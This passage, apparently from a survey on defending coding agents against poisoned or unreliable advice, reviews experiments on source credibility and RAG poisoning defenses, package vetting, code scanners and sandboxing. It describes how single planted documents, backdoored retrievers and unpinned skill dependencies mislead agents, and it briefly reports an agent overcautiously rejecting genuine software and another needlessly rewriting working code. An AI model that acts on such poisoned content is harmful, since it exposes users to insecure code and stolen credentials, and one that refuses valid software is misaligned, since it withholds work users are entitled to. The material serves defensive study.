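Suppose an unsound package would steal keys worth $10,000, and checking it costs $5 in time and computing. After four independent recommendations, the remaining risk is about 4.7%, an expected loss of about $470, so the agent should still check. Checking is worthwhile until the risk falls below 0.05%, which on these figures would take nine independent recommendations. If the agent works in an isolated environment with nothing to steal and can lose at most $50 of time, the expected loss is about $2.35 and the check isn't worth making.

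The formula holds only if the check always finds the problem. A check that catches half of all bad packages prevents only half of the expected loss, and the time people spend on false alarms also counts against it. Still, the formula shows why an agent should be stricter about package names and download addresses than about function arguments.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The models had to choose one answer, first with no source given for either table and then with a made-up source attached to each. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

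The models broadly preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is worrying because people can buy followers.

Repetition often overrode these preferences. The researchers strengthened the social media side of a conflict with a government source. The right-hand column of the next table gives the average change in the models' source preference, in percentage points.

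| Social media side | Change |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, with the table shown twice | 33.9 |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, with the table shown once | 6.2 |

The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources supported it. In the package example, this would mean treating copies of a page almost like independent pages.

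Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced repetition's effect, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Further training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference.

Chen and colleagues' test of a repeated source on Gemini 3 Flash suggests that newer models may be less easily swayed. The two experiments differ in other ways too, since Schuster, Gautam and Markert didn't let models reason before answering. They also found that asking a model which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict which source it favors when it has to choose between facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two methods gave significant results in opposite directions.

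### Knowing which source is better and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) studied this gap between recognising a better source and relying on it. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models, including several recent commercial ones. In one test, two sources gave conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped only the track records. A model that always followed the better record would change its answer every time, giving an effect of 100 points.

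The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much a model's choices changed when the reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
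| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record when asked, but how much they used that knowledge ranged from not at all to fully. A model that used track records well didn't necessarily account well for whether sources were independent. GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 makes it look somewhat worse than it is, because in a more direct test its choices changed by 42.3 points when two speakers had separate records instead of sharing one.

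In that test, Qwen3.5-27B followed the Bayesian example. Repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 points, having a second speaker pass it on changed them by 5.7, and adding a separate record changed them by 58.7. However, the scenarios included the origin of every report. Web pages rarely include theirs, so an agent would first have to work out which pages share an origin.

Telling models how to weigh the evidence helped some of them. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and to 64.4 when it also put them in a structured list and gave a rule for weighing them. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 points with the same additions, while a smaller model stayed below one point throughout.

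Another part of the study added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact. Eleven of the 13 models then answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. Models that weigh conflicting evidence very differently can still agree once someone has verified the answer, which is a good reason to verify a disputed fact when possible rather than weigh the sources.

### Trust ratings and instructions to verify

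An obvious remedy is to have the model rate each source before it answers. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Their main method breaks a draft answer into claims, checks each one against every retrieved document, and tells the model which claims some documents support and others contradict. The model then answers again.

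This conflict feedback raised the accuracy of one open model, gpt-oss-20b, from 82.60% to 85.03%. Having a model rate the trustworthiness of the documents as well raised it only to 85.19%, a further gain of one or two correct answers per thousand questions that could easily be chance. This suggests that pointing out a disagreement helps more than asking for a general opinion of each source. But the researchers describe this as a small preliminary experiment on a single model, so it doesn't show that ratings are useless.

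The feedback could also mislead a model. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages wrongly reported that chewing it was illegal too. Across the questions where gpt-oss-20b's first answer conflicted with some of the documents, the feedback corrected 64% of the wrong answers and made about 4% of the right ones wrong.

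*DRNOISE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that do their own searching. To answer each of its 100 questions, an agent must combine several records, for example to find which supplier had a valid certificate and also delivered on time. When the researchers added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1.

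GPT-5.4 accepted false answers more often from respectable-looking documents than from a hesitant, anonymous forum post, but official status did not raise the rate further. Among the questions it could answer without the false document, it accepted the false answer in 54% of cases with the forum post, 84% with a trade magazine's review, and 83% with an official audit report.

In a single set of runs, a general instruction to verify evidence increased GPT-5.4's correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two more specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from the underlying records, raised the number to 67 and 64. The people who wrote those two instructions knew what the attack looked like, so these results probably overstate what a general standing prompt could do. When the model received all the relevant records at the start, it answered 91 questions correctly despite the false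 document. Most of the failures therefore came from how the agent searched and when it stopped, not from an inability to reason about the records.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) found much the same with older models in an artificial web of 15,476 articles. One false article at the top of the first search results reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted and remained confident in their wrong answers.

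All of these experiments tested factual claims, not code. Code should be easier to check in one respect, because an agent can run it, which it can't do with a fictional person's date of birth. But code is also harder to judge, because methods that look for conflict need two sources that disagree, and a tutorial that leaves out a path check doesn't contradict anything. A coding agent could follow the best advice on conflicting sources and still copy the unsafe download function. Even for factual research, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim all the way to the reliability of its source.

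### Fixed rankings or the model's judgement

Developers can rank sources in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, gives most models a standard prompt with an instruction to prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and good journalism. Such a ranking takes little effort to write, and people can read and correct it. Switching models can completely change how an agent uses a source's track record, and a fixed ranking should make different models behave more alike.

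The best evidence for a fixed rule in programming comes from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, as if the file were out of date. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature, with and without a sentence in the user's own settings that gave existing code priority over documentation.

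| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 90.1% | Not reported |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. Xu and Wu attribute this to harnesses delivering instruction files as orders that outrank anything the agent reads in the code. A rule about ordinary documentation might therefore have a smaller effect.

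The experiment also couldn't measure the harm the rule can do, because the code was the better guide in every project. Sun and colleagues found that agents also copy flaws from the code around them. "Follow the code" is the wrong rule if a project's old code lacks the path check and its new documentation requires one.

Any ranking by type of source can put a bad page above a good one. A ranking that puts official documentation first would have favoured the llms.txt files with unowned package names over a forum post that warned about them. An attacker who knows the ranking can also concentrate on getting a page into the top category. A model that judges each case could, in principle, take into account that the forum post includes a repeatable test and that the official page was last revised two years ago. The experiments so far give little reason to expect models to do this reliably, but the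 differences between models suggest that developers can make them better at it.

A sensible compromise is to fix the ranking of sources by type of claim. No web page should override the project's own environment on which version is installed, or the registry on who currently publishes a package. The agent has to weigh the evidence when the question is whether one library suits a task better than another, because no source is a natural authority on that. None of these studies tested this division, though Xu and Wu make a related suggestion, that models should obey rules in an instruction file but check its descriptions against the code.

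### The cost of too much suspicion

A more suspicious agent rejects good advice as well as bad. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured this with invented workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source backed its estimate with a detailed method and statistics, but in some versions the statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people surveyed. When models reviewed this source alone, they usually spotted the most obvious of these errors. When they saw it alongside the other three, they trusted it almost as much as a source with valid statistics.

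The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. In the table, 0 means a model ignored the source and followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the source's estimate.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before and with the checklist | Valid statistics, before and with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
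| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general scepticism without real discernment. That seems slightly too harsh for these three models, since the checklist reduced trust in the bad source more than in the good one. But the good evidence also lost influence, even though the instructions named the errors in advance. In the other three models, the checklist either barely changed trust in the impossible statistics or increased it. The models did better when they judged a source in isolation, which suggests that an agent should examine a source alone before comparing it with others, though the study didn't test this as a remedy.

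A coding agent can cause problems by refusing good advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected real software as well as invented software, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes distrusted genuine corrections to outdated versions. An agent that rejects such a correction keeps the old version, which can leave the project less secure. If the agent instead asks a person about every unfamiliar name, an overnight job may wait until morning.

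New and small projects would suffer most. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) tested six models on real programming questions and found that they already tend to choose established, widely used libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) notes that well-maintained libraries often give more reliable code, but that this preference makes newer and possibly better ones harder to discover and slower to spread.

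In the package example, if honest pages recommend a sound package 60% of the time, only 13% of sound packages will have all four recommendations. An agent that required all four would reject the other 87%. Rejecting them would make it harder for those packages to gain the users who might recommend them, while an attacker could write the missing recommendations.

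## Checks that do not rely on the source being honest

Anyone can fake a good reputation, a recent date and several agreeing pages, so these cues are of limited use. Other checks examine the file, code or package itself, or limit the damage if it is bad. Most work in much the same way whether the author lied or made an honest mistake. Each misses something, so a team that combines several needs to know whether they miss the same things.

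### Choosing and signing sources

A team can restrict its agents to documentation and packages from chosen publishers, and use digital signatures to confirm that a file comes from one of them. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software recomputes the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone without the secret key signed it.

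Comparing hashes would have exposed the mismatched plugins in AIR Security's disclosure. But a signature doesn't show whether a file's contents are good. The companies whose llms.txt files named unowned packages could have signed those files.

A trusted publisher can also turn out to be an attacker or lose control of an account. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024 had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package. A signature does not protect against a trusted insider, or against a thief who has also obtained the signing key.

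When a short list of sources doesn't cover a task, the agent falls back on what its model learned in training, which may be outdated. A team also can't count on the agent to verify signatures, since no model in Shan's experiment ever ran a command to do so. The harness or package manager has to run the check and reject files that fail it.

### Scanning stored examples

Before any agent retrieves from a collection of code examples, a team can run a program that scans it for dangerous patterns or for examples that differ statistically from the rest. Someone then reviews or deletes whatever the program flags.

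Poisoned examples are usually rare, which makes most alarms false even with a good scanner. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 examples and 70 of them are poisoned, the same 0.7% share as in the main experiment by Gadey and colleagues. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Then

alarms = 0.90 × 70 + 0.02 × 9,930 ≈ 63 + 199 = 262

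| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 63 | 7 |
| Sound | 199 | 9,731 |

Only 24% of the scanner's alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 44 hours to find 63 of the 70 poisoned examples. If there were 7 poisoned examples instead of 70, the scanner would raise about 206 alarms, and 6 would be real.

The team could skip the review and delete all 262 flagged examples, which would remove 2% of its sound examples and still leave the seven poisoned ones the scanner missed. That makes sense for a large collection of interchangeable snippets, but not for a company's only notes on an internal system. If the scanner looks for insecure code rather than signs of an attack, some of the 199 unpoisoned examples may also be worth deleting because they are insecure by accident.

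The error rates in this example are invented, and real detectors can do much worse. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested three detectors on planted Python examples from an attack that also tampered with the search model. One detector caught 55% to 75% of the planted examples, depending on the target, and another caught none.

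The remaining detector, KillBadCode, looks for unusual words in the code and removed 55% to 70% of the planted examples, but only by accident. It never flagged the words the researchers had inserted, and it flagged exactly the same words when they ran it on a clean collection. Without the clean run, the removals would have looked like successful detection.

Even a clean collection doesn't guarantee secure code, because models also introduce weaknesses themselves, and security guidance like CodeGuarder's only reduces the problem.

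### Combining answers from separate documents

A system can try to keep a few bad documents from deciding the answer, rather than trying to remove every one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately for each document, or for each small group, and a program combines the answers. Ordinary retrieval puts all the documents into one prompt, where a single bad one can affect everything the model writes.

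One version extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a keyword within an answer doesn't raise its count. The model then writes a final answer using only the keywords with high counts. Another version builds the answer token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when working from each document separately. No document can add more than 1 to a token's total, so one bad document can't outweigh nine that agree.

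This limit let Xiang and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy that holds whatever the attacker writes. With one bad document among ten, that minimum was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for questions with short written answers. In their tests on the short-answer questions, two real attacks each succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% without the defence. When five of the ten documents were bad, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.

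The guarantee depends on useful, honest documents outnumbering the bad ones, and irrelevant documents don't count. If a search returns one good page, one bad page and eight irrelevant ones, the vote is a tie.

Later methods try to preserve more information or reduce the computation needed to generate so many answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses another model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of documents whose answers are consistent and passes those documents on in full. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The method's main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are bad and that the contradiction test is rarely wrong.

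Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating an answer for every document. They form small combinations of the retrieved documents, compare the embeddings of those combinations, and look for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. In one test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack success rate fell to 1% and accuracy was 71%. The method needs a majority of clean combinations. If b of the K documents are bad and each combination contains n documents, then

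C(K − b, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With two bad documents among ten, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, so the condition holds. Only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are clean, so it fails. A collection can therefore have a large majority of good documents and still not meet the condition.

Long code is harder to combine than short factual answers. Two correct download functions may use different libraries and variable names, so counting shared keywords reveals little about whether they agree. Adding up next-token probabilities could mix two designs into a program that doesn't run. ReliabilityRAG avoids this by passing on whole documents, but its contradiction test can't detect an omission like the missing path check. And if seven of ten honest tutorials leave out the check, a majority vote will choose the unsafe version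 even without an attacker.

The approach looks more promising for short questions that arise while coding, such as which package a vendor recommends or which encryption mode to use. The pages still have to be independent, because an attacker who controls six of ten pages can decide the vote. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on answering questions and writing short biographies, so their results don't show how well it would protect a coding agent.

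### Analysing the generated code

Checking the finished code can catch a weakness whether it came from training data, a retrieved example or the model's own habits. Functional tests, which check that the program does its job, are poor at catching these weaknesses.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against the running program. Six recent agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result. So for every agent, at least about two thirds of the working programs were insecure.

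Each vulnerability appeared in three tasks, which asked for a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The best agent produced working, secure code in all three for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Nobody had planted bad advice, and the agents had no internet access. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, so everyday code is probably safer. Still, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar result on its own tasks, where more than 70% of the working code had exploitable vulnerabilities.

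Trying an attack on the running program is the most direct security test. For the download function, the test would request a file outside the permitted folder and check that the program refuses. Somebody has to think of the attack first, though. A program that does nothing also passes every such test, so developers need functional tests too. Security tests also have to observe what the program does. Wu and colleagues replaced many existing security tests that checked the source text, because a program could sometimes pass them just by containing the right comments.

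Static analysers search any program for known patterns, so they don't need a specific attack. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, flagged path traversal in the unrestricted image function that Morkonda and colleagues got from Gemini, but not in watsonx's safer version. A routine scan can therefore work well for this kind of flaw. But CodeQL found no instances of six of the study's twelve weakness classes, three of which its queries didn't cover.

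Measuring how many flaws such tools miss requires checking the same programs by hand. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, did this for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o and found that 39% contained the weakness the task was meant to test. The 2025 study of planted Python examples made a similar comparison on 100 programs and included a language model as a reviewer.

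| Checker | Programs | Vulnerable programs caught | Secure programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1,080 | 34% | About 11% |
| Semgrep | 1,080 | 54% | About 32% |
| Bandit | 100 | 21% | 6% |
| Language model | 100 | 71% | 23% |

Firouzi and Ghafari found that 67% of CodeQL's alarms and 52% of Semgrep's were correct, so 33% and 48% were false. Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged a similar number of safe ones. These errors offset each other in the total, so Semgrep passed 60% of the programs, close to the 61% that human reviewers passed.

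At Semgrep's error rates, scanning the 10,000 stored examples would raise about 3,200 alarms, of which 38 would be real. At CodeQL's, the scan would raise about 1,100 alarms, of which 24 would be real. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the study's tasks were chosen for their association with particular weaknesses.

Running a second analyser may add little. When CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged a program, they were right 76% of the time, but together they flagged only 30% of the vulnerable ones. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs. Semgrep flagged 363 of the same programs and found nothing that Bandit missed.

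*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the worst result, in which six analysers missed 88 of 90 flaws that a mathematical method had proved to exist. Most were integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool found the flaws. The figure covers only flaws that the tool could prove, so it shows a real gap in what the analysers detect but not their general failure rate.

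Analysers can do much better with queries suited to the weaknesses being tested. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL queries that others had already inspected and corrected. The researchers checked 40 verdicts by hand, balanced between flagged and unflagged programs, and disagreed with three, which were one false alarm and two missed flaws.

A general scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that code is secure. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that CodeQL found nothing in 53.6% of 7,696 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. If CodeQL misses as much there as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, many of those files contain flaws.

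A separate review by a language model is a useful addition. The models in Blain and Noiseux's study recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws when asked to review their own code, roughly in line with the 71% in the table and with Sun and colleagues' result for newer agents. Language-model review raised more false alarms than Bandit or CodeQL, but fewer than Semgrep.

### Approving packages

Before an agent installs a package, the harness can check the package's name, source and version against a list the team has approved. Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install program applied automatic rules to the same three properties. An approved list blocks misspelled names, names that models invent and unowned names that strangers have claimed, without the need to detect malware. It also blocks every good package that nobody has reviewed yet, so unusual tasks take longer.

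Approval covers only the code that exists at the time of review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at SafeDep, a software security company, in which a skill's script named a package without fixing its version. The package was harmless or didn't exist when the skill was reviewed, but a malicious release published later would run without any change to the skill's own files.

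A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in a project, including transitive dependencies, and often a hash as well. It would also have kept an existing project on its old dependencies when the PromptMink attackers added a new dependency to their bait package. But someone still has to keep checking the locked versions against a vulnerability database and install updates, any of which could be malicious.

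Waiting periods, or cooldowns, are meant to give researchers and registries time to find and remove a malicious release before most people install it. In July 2025, GitHub added the option to Dependabot, its program for proposing dependency updates. Several package managers, including npm and uv, also have one.

Tanaka and colleagues looked for Dependabot cooldowns in 1,462 popular GitHub projects. By the end of April 2026, 135 projects (about 9%) had adopted one at some point. Counting each package system within a project separately, they found 251 cases with a cooldown still in place. Of these, 97.2% had a general delay, and 64.3% of those delays were seven days. One project outside these totals used the wrong name for the setting, so its four-day cooldown had no effect.

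The study didn't measure whether cooldowns stop attacks. A seven-day cooldown would probably have been too short for the first malicious PromptMink package, which appeared in September 2025 and stayed on npm until 7 October. Cooldowns also delay useful fixes, including security fixes unless the tool exempts them. Dependabot's cooldown covers only the updates it proposes, so if an agent runs an install command itself, the package manager has to enforce the delay.

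Official guidance supports several of these measures in general terms. In its Secure Software Development Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to keep verifying outside components throughout the components' life cycle. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommended provenance records and digital signatures for data used to train and run AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, included data poisoning and supply-chain weaknesses in its 2025 list for language model applications. These documents can help a team decide what to require, but they don't give error rates for the checks.

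### Limiting what a mistake can reach

If the other checks fail, the damage depends on what the agent's programs can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts their access to files, networks and credentials, regardless of whether the code is good. A hostile package can't steal keys that aren't in the sandbox or send data to an address that the sandbox blocks.

The agent still needs enough access to do its work. A team could, for example, allow connections only to an approved registry. The agent could then install packages, but the test packages in Hertz and colleagues' study couldn't have contacted the researchers' server. A sandbox doesn't help with the unsafe download function, because the function causes no harm where the agent writes it. It leaks files only after release, when it runs on a server that holds real files.

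In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories to see how projects configure agents in practice. The sample contained 2,660 agent set-ups and 511 skill collections. Many set-ups use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. These tools often run as installed packages. The table shows the security problems the researchers found in the set-ups.

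| Configuration | Set-ups |
|---|---|
| MCP tool package without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) |
| Skill that approves a broad range of commands in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) |

Among the 1,063 set-ups that used MCP, 24.5% had a tool package without a fixed version. A later release of such a package can change what the agent runs, which is the weakness SafeDep demonstrated. Approval to run any Python program is a broad permission, because it lets the agent do almost anything the surrounding system doesn't block.

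These figures describe settings in files rather than what agents did. A sandbox or company policy may make a broad permission harmless, and the researchers didn't measure how often teams use either. The researchers also found many of the repositories through topics and lists that advertise agent tools, so private company projects may differ.

Automated checks can also be wrong, as Kapner and colleagues' survey shows. Their scanner treated permission to use a file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can start other programs. A separate script they wrote to audit the scanner made the same assumption. They removed 62 findings because, according to Claude Code's documentation, the permission doesn't automatically approve those uses. Another rule, which looked for credentials that could leak over the network, flagged six repositories, and all six were false alarms.

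Kapner and colleagues recommend pinning tool versions, narrowing permissions to the commands a task needs, and having harnesses show users which versions will run. They have not tested how much these changes would help.

### Matching the checks to the advice

Two checks work best together when they fail for different reasons. A signature check and an approved publisher list can both let through a malicious release from a trusted account, but a waiting period or a sandbox might still limit the harm.

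| Kind of poisoned advice | Checks that address it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure examples in training data | Attack tests and analysis of the finished code | Flaws that no test or rule covers |
| Vulnerable examples in a retrieval collection | Scanning the collection, analysis of the finished code, and separate answers for short questions | Disguised examples and flaws that most sources share |
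| Search results or package pages that promote a hostile package | Approved lists, waiting periods and sandboxes | Malware that nobody detects during the wait, if the sandbox leaves it useful access |
| False entries in shared documentation or skills | Selected sources, hashes of reviewed versions, and approved lists for any packages they name | Bad content that a reviewer accepted |
| Outdated documentation | Functional tests for removed functions, vulnerability databases for old versions, and code analysis for unsafe settings | Old settings that still work and match no rule |
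| Unowned or invented package names | Approved lists, and waiting periods for new packages | Without a list, a stranger's package that is older than the waiting period |
| Wrong names, registries or versions in setup files | Approved names and registries, vulnerability databases and sandboxes | New flaws in approved versions |
| Tutorials that are insecure by mistake | Attack tests and analysis of the finished code | Flaws that nobody thought to test for |
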